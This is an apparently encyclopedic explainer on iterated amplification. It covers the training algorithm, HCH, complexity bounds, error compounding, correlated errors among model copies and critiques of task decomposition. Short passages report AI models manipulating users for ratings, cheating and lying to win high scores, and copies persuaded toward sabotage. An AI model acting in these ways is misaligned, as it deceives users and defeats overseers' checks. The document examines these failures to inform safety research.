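# Recursive Task Decomposition in Iterated Amplification

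## How amplification trains a model on tasks nobody can judge directly

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training a machine-learning model on tasks that are too hard for a person to perform or judge. A person splits such a task into smaller parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the whole task. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. The person can use the improved model to take on larger tasks, and the cycle repeats.

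Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification as a contribution to AI safety. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a concrete training algorithm. The algorithm depends throughout on decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers help with the whole. The model can in principle keep improving past the level of the people who train it, but only as long as people can find useful ways to split larger and larger tasks.

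### Where a training signal comes from

Training a model requires a signal that shows which outputs are better, and this can come as labels, demonstrations or rewards. For some tasks, a short program can supply the signal, such as one that scores a game of Go or checks whether a list of numbers is in order. For other tasks, people supply it, for instance by labelling images or judging how well a car drives.

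Neither source works for tasks that Christiano and his co-authors call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, doing frontier scientific research, securing a large computer network or designing a transit system. No program can score a transit design, and no single person can absorb enough about a whole city's travel to judge one well. A developer could train a model to imitate planners' judgments, but those may be far from the best available. The developer could instead train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take about ten years to collect.

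Developers often settle for a proxy, a quick measure that tends to correlate with what they care about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and probably related to long-term benefit to society. But a model trained hard on it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

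The worry has become more concrete since 2018. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder problem seen in everyday work with AI systems, which is that the apparent quality of their outputs is improving faster than the actual quality, especially where checking is hard. Neither piece tests amplification, but both suggest that the shortage of good training signals has persisted through several generations of models.

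### One round, step by step

Amplification tries to build a training signal for large tasks out of signals for small ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the 2018 paper, says this requires that a person who cannot do the whole task can still identify clear smaller components of a given piece of it, and that a person can do very small instances directly. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. After many more splits, the question might be whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can answer.

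The 2018 paper writes H for the human expert and X for the model in training. H working together with several copies of X forms the amplified system, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. All tasks take the form of questions. Faced with a question $Q$, H asks a subquestion $Q_1$, gets an answer $A_1$ from a copy of X, asks $Q_2$, and so on for a fixed number $k$ of subquestions before writing a final answer $A$:

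$$Q_i = H(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}), \qquad A_i = X(Q_i), \qquad A = H(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k)$$

An independent copy of X answers each subquestion, and H can use the earlier answers to choose the next one.

In the transit example, which the paper works out in an appendix, the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H asks one copy of X to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to look for risks in each. Suppose the copies report that the first design would serve more people, cost a fifth more, and need a tunnel through unstable ground. H then has to decide whether the extra service justifies the extra money and the danger. More facts would help, but part of the decision is a value judgment. H writes down a verdict, which ends the amplification half of the round.

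The other half is distillation, which trains X to produce the same verdict from the original question alone. If the training works, X can compare two transit designs in one step, roughly as well as H and three copies of X could before. H can then use X as a helper on a larger question of which comparing two designs is only one part, such as how a city should spend its transport budget over twenty years.

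This leaves open how X learned to compare total costs in the first place. It did so in the same way, earlier in training. The appendix divides the transit question several levels down, and read from the bottom up it gives a possible order of learning:

| Question that X learns to answer | What H asks copies of X on the way |
|---|---|
| What did a comparable project cost? | Nothing; H answers unaided |
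| Which design would cost less to build? | What comparable projects cost; how this project differs from them |
| Which design has the lower total cost? | Construction costs; maintenance costs; disruption and other non-financial costs; how to weigh costs now against costs later |
| Which design is better? | Usefulness; total cost; risks |

A person working with several copies of a model can answer questions that the model can't answer alone. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives an example in which a question-answering system replies "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks the same system how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The system already had the relevant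 facts, and the person contributed only the choice of questions and one division.

Real questions often involve a lot of material, such as a request to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. Without reading the whole document, H can look at small parts where necessary and divide the question into smaller ones that each depend on less of the text, until only questions about isolated facts remain. The method can therefore handle tasks that involve more material than any one person could take in.

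### The four processes of the 2018 algorithm

Training a neural network takes a great many examples, and a person who had to coordinate copies of X for every one of them would never finish. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Their algorithm runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the software records every decision in a transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
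2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict what H did: which subquestions H asked, and what final answer H gave.
3. H′ takes over H's role. Together with copies of X it answers many more questions, and the software stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains by ordinary supervised learning on the stored pairs $(Q, A)$.

H′ has much less to learn than X. To compare transit designs, it has to learn to ask about usefulness, cost and risk, and how H weighs the answers, but it doesn't have to know what a tunnel costs. According to the paper, H′ should therefore need far less data than X, which is why the method saves human effort. In the paper's experiments, which used five algorithmic puzzles and a program in place of the person, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers.

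The first process has to keep running while X is learning, because H′ must predict how H reacts to X's answers, and those answers keep changing. A transcript from early in training shows H responding to nonsensical answers, so it does little to help H′ predict what H would do with a competent cost estimate.

X's training questions also have to cover every kind of subquestion that might come up, not only the questions that interest the developer. A model trained only on "which design is better?" would not help H with a subquestion about maintenance costs. For the puzzles, the researchers could start with a suitable mix of questions, but for realistic tasks they leave it to the system's designer to construct one.

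Distillation can use reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. The amplified system scores X's outputs, and X trains to get high scores. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would need this version, though they did not test it.

### Why X starts by copying H

X starts by answering at random. H asks it subquestions, but the replies are useless, so H can only answer questions that a person can answer alone. At first, the amplified system is therefore no more capable than H alone, and X learns to copy H's answers to simple questions, as in ordinary training on human examples.

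Once X gives sensible answers to simple questions, H can break a slightly harder question into simple ones and get useful answers from X. X then learns to answer the slightly harder questions directly, so H can use it to tackle questions that are harder still. Over time, H spends less effort answering and more coordinating. The paper suggests that H might eventually let X find good subquestions too.

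Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe this as a sequence of models, in which the current system answers the simpler questions and a more powerful successor trains on the combined answers:

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

Dividing training into distinct stages is a useful simplification. OpenAI's announcement also does this, with small subtasks first and composite ones later. In the algorithm itself, all four processes run at once, and X improves gradually along with the system it imitates.

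X always lags somewhat behind the amplified system because it rarely imitates that system perfectly. The copies must therefore improve H's answers by more than X loses in imitating them, or training stalls. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest requirement because the collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies of X together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

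The paper also compares the amplified system with a human organisation and finds the system's task easier in some respects. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work, and they have no office politics or conflicting incentives to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps, so the paper predicts that coordinated copies of X will outperform a single copy. The analogy gives this assumption some support, but colleagues in a firm share years of context, while a copy of X that answers one subquestion may have very little. The paper leaves a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

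### One split per round, and no tree at the end

A system trained by amplification does not answer questions by working through a tree of smaller questions, either during training or afterwards. Readers can easily think it does, because descriptions of amplification often show such a tree, with the main question at the top and ever smaller questions below.

During training, each answer involves a single level of splitting. When H asks a copy of X which transit design has the lower total cost, that copy answers directly, without consulting further copies about construction and maintenance, because X learned from the results of that split earlier. Depth builds up over successive rounds of training. With three subquestions per question, the tenth model approximates a tree containing 29,524 consultations with H, but producing one of its training answers takes only three calls to the ninth model.

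After training, X answers a question directly, without using the tree. Its training rewarded it only for matching the amplified system's answers, not for reaching them the same way, so it may well learn to treat the problem as a whole. For example, a model trained on many comparisons of transit designs might learn patterns in route maps that predict trouble, without internally representing separate estimates of usefulness, cost and risk.

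Christiano and colleagues count this freedom as a strength. They write that people can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, but that solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Amplification uses the division only to produce training data. They contrast this with recursive model architectures, in which the trained model itself has a recursive structure.

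A person can read and check H's splits to see where a training answer came from, but the splits don't explain how the finished model, X, reaches its answers. Someone who wants to know why X prefers one design can ask H to split the question again and look at the parts, but that may turn up reasons that played no role in X's answer.

### The comparison with expert iteration and AlphaZero

Amplification closely resembles expert iteration, a training method in which a slow search improves on a fast neural network's choices and the network then learns to imitate the search. The best-known examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which extended the approach to chess and shogi.

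Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares amplification to the way AlphaGo Zero learns. AlphaGo Zero learns to predict from a board position which move it will eventually choose and which player will win. To pick a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game, and uses both predictions to decide which continuations to focus on. It then trains its move prediction on the result of the search. Better predictions improve the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate. In amplification, X corresponds to the move prediction, and H with several copies of X corresponds to the search.

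The parallel does not extend to how success is measured, because amplification has no external standard like the rules of Go. Those rules determine who has won, and the search works towards that result. In amplification, what makes one transit design better than another is implicit in how H divides the question and weighs the replies, so X has to learn this standard while learning to meet it. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

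When Christiano reposted his essay on the forum LessWrong in 2019, the commenter Charlie Steiner pressed this point. Steiner noted that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside its own predictions. Another commenter asked whether amplification was also grounded, since the recursion eventually reaches a person with no model to consult. Steiner agreed that it is grounded when H is producing training data, but not when the system is running on its own simulations. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said that this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

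The difference matters most when the model picks up an error. If AlphaGo Zero overrates a certain kind of position, it loses games from that position, and training on those losses corrects the error. If H habitually underweights maintenance costs, X learns to do the same, and H then relies on X's answers for larger questions. No step in the loop would reveal the mistake. In a 2018 reply to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out another difference, which is that people understand Monte Carlo tree search. Nobody has a comparable account of how a person's way of dividing questions improves the answers, or of how long it would keep improving them.

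### Origins of the idea

Christiano worked out the method in blog posts before there was an algorithm to test. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute supported some of this work, including *Capability amplification*, which he posted in October 2016. Because it is hard to say what a powerful AI system ought to do, the essay proposes defining a transformation that turns any policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) into a better one, rather than defining a good policy directly. Christiano had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad. Morgan S's *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026), a look back at Christiano's essay of the same name, dates that essay to November 2016 and credits it with making work on AI built from existing techniques the standard approach to alignment. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017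 and the OpenAI announcement a year later. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field, reports that alignment researchers discussed amplification far more than its two main rivals of the time, debate and recursive reward modelling, but that the people behind all three soon turned their engineering work to training language models on human feedback.

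## Theory: what repeated splitting could reach and what it costs

In January 2016 Christiano gave the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", to the ideal that amplification approximates. In *Humans consulting HCH* he imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

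The connection to training is easier to see if the tree has a bottom. Let $\text{HCH}_0$ be H working alone, and let each later system be H with access to copies of the one before:

$$\text{HCH}_0 = H, \qquad \text{HCH}_n = \text{Amplify}^H(\text{HCH}_{n-1})$$

This series approaches HCH as $n$ grows. The first model in training learns to copy H, so the $n$th model approximates $\text{HCH}_{n-1}$. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that training can never reach HCH, because each level takes another round of training and HCH is defined as having infinitely many levels.

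Defining HCH lets researchers ask whether it would give good answers separately from whether training gets close to it. In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano shows that repeated amplification always amounts to a simply described arrangement of copies of H, and argues that under mild assumptions it converges to a fixed point much like HCH. If that fixed point can't do a task, better training won't help. His test case is whether people who have never learned calculus, each working for a single day, could write a textbook on general relativity.

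The infinite version doesn't always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the definition. The finite versions, $\text{HCH}_n$, avoid this problem because someone at the bottom has to answer without help.

### The size of the tree

If every task splits into $b$ subtasks and the recursion depth is $d$, the full tree contains

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

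nodes. With three subquestions per task and a depth of 10, that comes to 88,573, of which 59,049 are leaf tasks. One more level would roughly triple the total. With five subquestions per task, a tree of the same depth would have over 12 million nodes.

Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research non-profit Ought (2018) described a version in which each person spends at most about 15 minutes on a node. At that rate, answering one question with the 88,573-node tree would take about 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work for one person. Stuhlmüller noted that automating 90% of the steps would not make the scheme practical. The remaining tenth still grows exponentially, and in this example two more levels would bring the human workload almost back to its original level.

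Distillation avoids running the full tree, because each call to the current model replaces a whole subtree. A call at the top of this tree replaces 29,524 nodes. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed between 3 and 10 calls per question. Training each of ten levels on a million questions, with three calls per question, would take 30 million calls, whereas running the full tree for a million questions would take almost 89 billion consultations.

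Replacing a subtree with a model saves computation only if the model faithfully reproduces the subtree's result, and there is no guarantee that a network of fixed size can do this for an exponentially large computation. Stuhlmüller expected that some domains would be hard to distill efficiently. He hoped that repeated rounds would eventually use the network's full capacity, a more modest aim than matching HCH.

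### What the next level needs

Each trained level supports the next only if H working with several copies of X outperforms one copy by more than distillation loses, and if X's training has covered the subquestions that H asks. Even a small net gain compounds over many rounds. Suppose the amplified system scores 10% higher than X alone on some measure of performance, and the next model loses 4% of that score in imitating it. Each round then raises the score by 5.6%, and ten rounds raise it by 72%. If the next model loses 10% instead, each round lowers the score by 1%.

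When X's score stops rising, comparing X with the amplified system helps locate the cause. If the amplified system still outperforms X, the splits are working and the problem is in distillation, so a larger network or more training might help. If the amplified system does no better than X, X has nothing new to imitate, and improving the network won't fix that. H may be unable to find a useful split, or X may answer the resulting subquestions poorly. Testing X on those subquestions would distinguish the two cases.

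*Capability amplification* defines terms for this kind of stopping point. A policy C is reachable from a policy A if amplifying A gives something at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C through intermediate policies. An obstruction is a line between weaker and stronger policies that no amplification of a weaker one can cross. If a policy is unreachable, an obstruction exists.

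Christiano gives an artificial example in which H's brain encodes a random function on strings of bits. The only way to learn the function's value for a string is to read the string to H, one bit per second, and ask. If the whole procedure lasts $N$ seconds, no copy of H can hear a string longer than $N$ bits. A million copies can't evaluate the function on a longer string either, because a random function's values on short strings contain no information about its values on long ones. The example doesn't show whether real expertise ever behaves like this, but it rules out any proof that enough copies of a capable worker can always do what one worker with more time could do.

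Such ceilings may disappear above some threshold of starting ability. Computers have such a threshold, since a machine with a few basic instructions can run any program, given enough time and memory. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano asks whether a large enough group of very limited workers could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. He calls the workers universal if their group could become arbitrarily smart. The group may still lack the knowledge for some tasks, as long as it can work out how to obtain and use knowledge from outside. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he later proposed a more exact property, "ascription universality", which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Nobody has shown that people, or any real model, have either property.

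Stuhlmüller points out that it is easy to set up a tree of workers that can in principle run any algorithm, since people who pass small questions to one another can simulate a programming language. If the tree fails at a problem, it is because the workers couldn't come up with the right program by combining short tasks. Stuhlmüller therefore considers it essential that workers can also ask how to approach a problem, and how to find good approaches, rather than just splitting it in the first way that occurs to them.

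### Workers who see a page and workers who see a few words

How plausible universality looks depends heavily on how much each worker sees. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguishes two pictures of H that readers of Christiano's work often conflate. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as possible, understands ordinary requests, and uses common sense. A low-bandwidth overseer can process only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along without looking at it.

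The finite set would be small. Christiano guessed that $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and that $10^{30}$ would probably not be. According to Saunders, this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

The restriction is a security measure. Some input, such as a clever but misleading philosophical argument, might lead H to stop cooperating, and one corrupted copy could pass the argument on to others. H is more likely to encounter such an input when it reads more text, and a large tree adds many more chances. If every worker sees only a few words, developers could test a large share of what a worker might encounter. Christiano estimated that ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds for a year could produce about two million test queries, and that a targeted search would find problems at least ten times as efficiently.

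This plan needs splitting to make questions simpler in some measurable sense. Christiano's tentative measure starts from a random process for producing questions, which half the time picks a question and then takes one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that the process produces $Q$, the complexity of $Q$ is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Under one definition, which Christiano thought was certainly not the right one, a subquestion is simple if many different questions lead to it. "When did this event happen?" could come up in an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it is more probable than either inquiry. If each question has 16 subquestions, a split makes things simpler as long as someone who sees the subquestion has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Each split must therefore lose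 about five bits of information about the original question. The definition still shows that, under the low-bandwidth scheme, workers should be unable to tell what they are working on.

People lose abilities under these conditions. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, gave the example of translation. A fluent speaker can translate a sentence but may be unable to use the knowledge involved except by reading and translating the whole sentence. Christiano agreed, writing that after enough splitting the group might know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. He expected other methods to recover some of what was lost. He tried a game three times in which two debaters argued over what an image showed. A debater would support "it's a cat" with claims about pointed ears, then about lines and angles, and finally about the value of a single pixel, which the judge could check.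 He thought the honest side could win quite easily, which suggests that workers who see only single pixels could together classify an image.

Saunders adds that if H can only receive a finite set of inputs, developers could record H's response to each one and replace H with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables could do original science should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. Designers of the low-bandwidth version would have to spell out how to reason well, and could no longer rely on a sensible person to notice when something has gone wrong. The high-bandwidth version keeps that common sense but leaves the security problem unsolved. People who are optimistic about amplification often combine the advantages of both versions, and Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he had separated them.

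### What perfect workers could compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, provides exact results about trees of idealised workers. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applies it to several training methods, following the approach Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced for debate, a training method in which two models argue before a human judge.

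Hubinger models H as a procedure that can solve exactly the problems in P, the class a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. He also assumes that the trained model is optimal and that H can consult it during training. A method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which an optimal model always answers correctly.

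A two-player game shows how workers with little time can solve hard problems together. Suppose H must decide whether the player to move can force a win within 40 moves. H asks a copy about the position after each legal move, and answers yes if at least one of those positions is lost for the opponent. Each worker's job is trivial and the tree is only 40 levels deep, but with two legal moves per position it contains over two trillion nodes. Such problems are typical of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

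Hubinger's own proof that amplification accesses PSPACE uses a single long chain of workers. H carries out one step of a computer program, then sends the program's entire memory to a copy, which carries out the next step. The memory has to fit into a question of manageable length, which limits how much memory the program can use. He soon removed this limit in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), with help from Sam Eisenstat. Now H asks copies for the state of the program at step $i-1$ and for the few symbols of memory that matter to step $i$, and the copies work these out in the same way from earlier steps. Since $i$ can be extremely large and still be short to write down, amplification reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

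| Training method, with an optimal model | Problems that it provably reaches |
|---|---|
| Imitating H alone | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification with plain-text questions (weak HCH) | EXP |
| Amplification in which questions can contain pointers to texts of any length (strong HCH) | R, all problems that any computer program can decide |

These are lower bounds, so a method could turn out to be stronger than the table indicates.

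In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a closely related theorem about language models that can call themselves. A model whose active context holds on the order of $S$ tokens can solve any problem that takes up to about $2^{S}$ steps, if it can hand subtasks to fresh copies that return only their answers. Without recursion, a model would need an exponentially longer context. Their proof also avoids passing the memory along, since each copy receives the original input and a short index identifying one step and one position in memory. But each copy must still hold the part of the input it reads, so the theorem does not cover workers who see only a few words of a long document.

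Recursion depth limits how far these results apply to training. Yang and colleagues note that their construction may need exponential recursion depth. In iterated amplification, each round of training adds about one level, so a chain of $2^{50}$ steps would need around a quadrillion rounds unless the model learned to skip steps. The 40-move game needs only 40 levels. PSPACE is therefore the more relevant benchmark for amplification, even though reaching EXP is the stronger theoretical result.

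Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about what such results mean for real systems. One argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then no physical machine can be the optimal model in the proofs, so safety arguments about the optimal model don't apply to anything a developer could build. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, much as engineers have more trust in learning algorithms that provably converge under ideal conditions. The second commenter also disliked the stand-in for H, because complexity classes describe how effort grows with problem size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that is hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

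The results show that short working time does not by itself cap what a group can do. They don't address the part that worries most critics of amplification, because in every proof H already has a correct program and only needs to get it executed. Someone asked to compare two transit systems has no such program. In the proofs, neither H nor the model ever makes a mistake.

### How errors grow with depth

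Small error rates become large ones in a deep tree. Suppose that each task has two subtasks, that the answer is right only if both subanswers are right, and that errors are independent. If $p_d$ is the accuracy at depth $d$, then

$$p_{d+1} = p_d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_d = p_0^{\,2^d}$$

If each leaf task is done correctly 99% of the time, the final answer is correct about 72% of the time at depth 5. At depth 10, the answer depends on 1,024 leaf tasks and is correct about once in 30,000 tries.

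Many real tasks tolerate more error. A comparison of two transit designs can still be right even if the cost of one station is misestimated. But relying on several answers at once generally lowers accuracy, and Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once.

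Repetition can reverse the decline. Suppose that the system tries each subtask three times independently and takes the majority answer. If a single try succeeds with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. A try at the next level needs two such majority answers, so

$$q_{d+1} = \left(3q_d^2 - 2q_d^3\right)^2$$

The outcome depends on whether accuracy starts above or below about 80%, the point at which voting gains exactly as much as the need for two answers costs:

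| Accuracy of one try at a leaf task | Tries per answer | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 98% | 92% | 72% | about 0% |
| 99% | 3 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 85% | 3 | 88% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 3 | 71% | 49% | 2% | about 0% |

Above the threshold, the error rate at each level is roughly six times the square of the error rate below, so it shrinks very fast. Voting can be highly effective in practice if the errors are random slips. In one experiment, language models used it to complete more than a million steps of a puzzle. With distillation, voting adds a moderate amount of computation, since each training answer takes six calls instead of two. In a full tree of depth 10, voting would multiply the number of leaf tasks by almost 60,000.

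The calculation assumes that counting the votes never goes wrong. Software can compare three numbers perfectly, but somebody has to judge whether three essays on transit policy reach the same conclusion, and that judgment can be wrong. John von Neumann proposed majority voting for computers built out of unreliable parts, and he noticed that the part that takes the majority can fail too. Schulman (2003) explains that if this part errs at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than its inputs, for any input error rate below one half. In amplification the limit would be below one in six, because each answer also depends on two others.

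### Reliability amplification

Christiano saw accumulating errors as a threat to the whole method. If a group combines ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is harmful, and further rounds of amplification increase the risk. In October 2016 he proposed pairing each increase in capability with reliability amplification, a step that makes a policy that usually works do so more often.

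His basic scheme draws three agents from the current policy. They discuss the task, then each proposes an action and votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being malicious, the probability of drawing two malicious agents is on the order of $\varepsilon^2$. The usual danger is therefore one malicious agent alongside two good ones, and the scheme helps if the good agents are at all better than chance at recognising good proposals.

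Ordinary majority voting needs the correct answers to coincide, and in open-ended tasks they often don't. Christiano considers a policy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. Long projects make this problem worse. Three agents may each have a sound plan, but choosing one agent's first step commits the group to a plan that only that agent fully understands, so the other two can't take over if that agent fails later. The agents would have to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. They also need to be about equally capable, since a malicious agent much smarter than the others could sway the decision.

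Checking takes time that agents could have spent on the task, so reliability costs capability. Suppose that one round of capability amplification raises capability by $\Delta_c$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R_c$, while one round of reliability amplification lowers capability by $\Delta_r$ and divides the failure rate by $R_r$. The two together make progress if

$$\frac{\Delta_c}{\log R_c} > \frac{\Delta_r}{\log R_r}$$

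For example, if making the system more capable multiplies failures by 10 and each round of checking divides them by 3, it takes about two rounds of checking to offset the increase. Each round must then reduce capability by less than half of what was gained. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure meets this condition. He added that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

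### Why copies of one model fail together

All of this relies on errors being at least partly independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and training. *Universality and security amplification* illustrates the problem with copies of a person. If Christiano has a one-in-a-million chance of acting destructively on any given day, a group of his copies can outvote the one that does. But if a particular argument would persuade him to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

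A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) makes the distinction precise. Let $S$ be whatever the voters have in common on a given question, and let $p(S)$ be the chance that one voter is right given $S$. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that $p(S)$ is below one half. If shared factors never push $p(S)$ below one half, the majority's chance of being right still approaches one, only more slowly. If they sometimes do, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in those cases.

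Suppose that X is almost always right on 98% of leaf tasks but right only 30% of the time on the other 2%. Its average accuracy is about 98.5%, well above the 80% threshold. But on the 2% of tasks where X is usually wrong, a majority vote of three lowers accuracy from 30% to 22%, and a thousand votes lower it to practically zero, which leaves overall leaf accuracy at 98%. Even if every step above the leaves were perfect, a task that needs all 32 leaf answers at depth 5 would then come out right only about half the time. Voting also cannot catch a flawed argument if no voter can find the flaw.

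Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of this shared error real models have. They put 529 estimation questions to 15 open-weight models and collected 2.5 million answers. In one sense the copies were independent, since on a given question one copy's deviation from its model's average answer didn't predict another's. But the average itself was often badly off, and for the typical model this shared error made up about 91% of the variation in error across questions. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ between $N$ answers into an effective number of independent ones:

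$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.906$, thirty copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of thirty reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%, while answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. When the copies debated for three rounds, they converged on one another's answers without getting closer to the truth. The models were small by current standards and the questions required rough numerical estimates, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a frontier model that answers narrow subquestions.

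Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to stronger models. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) covers models that predict how individual people would vote. In it, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-served group. Developers would want high consistency from a leaf worker whose answers are right, but it also makes agreement among copies weak evidence that the answers are right.

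Attempts to make copies err differently have had limited success. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, didn't work in competition mathematics. Even a correlation of 0.3 between errors would reduce eight attempts there to 2.6 effective votes. Different models also tend to miss the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing models of similar accuracy cut error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but that no mixture beat the best model in it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 language models, concludes that when errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee grows.

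For inputs that fool every copy in the same way, Christiano proposed splitting the question further, so that no copy sees the whole misleading argument. He called this security amplification, and it is why he was interested in workers who see only a few words. It works only if the copies' blind spot affects the large question but not the smaller ones. If the copies also have blind spots on the leaf tasks, the majority gives the wrong answer, and distillation trains the next model to give that answer in a single step. H then consults several copies of the new model, all of which have learned the same mistake.

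## Theory: arguments that important tasks cannot be split

Critics of amplification worry most about tasks that H doesn't already have a program for. People would then have to come up with the key idea or the right split while each sees only a small part of the work.

### Workers who last one day

Eliezer Yudkowsky's test case in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is a group of copies of a bright worker who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for at most one day, which is long enough to learn algebra, and then stops for good. Yudkowsky asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This technique trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the full table of them (the Hessian).

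Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example, even though the technique had gone out of use, because he knew of no everyday picture that conveys it. Someone without calculus can understand a second derivative as acceleration. A similar metaphor for Hessian-free optimisation, good enough to use in an engineering design, may not exist, and a person who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent one. The ideas leading to the technique build on one another, and a worker who starts from arithmetic every morning runs out of time before the day ends.

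The workers could still produce an invention by following rules mechanically, each changing a symbol and passing the page on, so that together they run a program that does the inventing. Yudkowsky accepts that this could work, but he compares the workers to a dog trained to operate a computer. He also uses John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If one of those replies is a restaurant order, the person's taste in food doesn't influence it. Similarly, honest workers who don't understand the optimisation they are carrying out can't tell whether it serves a good purpose. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore compatible with the theorems about what trees of workers can compute. He doubts that the workers' good intentions would carry over to a system whose reasoning none of them can follow.

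He also argued that amplification can only draw out existing ability. Suppose a neural network plays somewhat better Go when it runs for more steps. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, continue running from there, and repeat the process. Without the outside standard that AlphaGo Zero has, play would improve only to the level where the original network settles.

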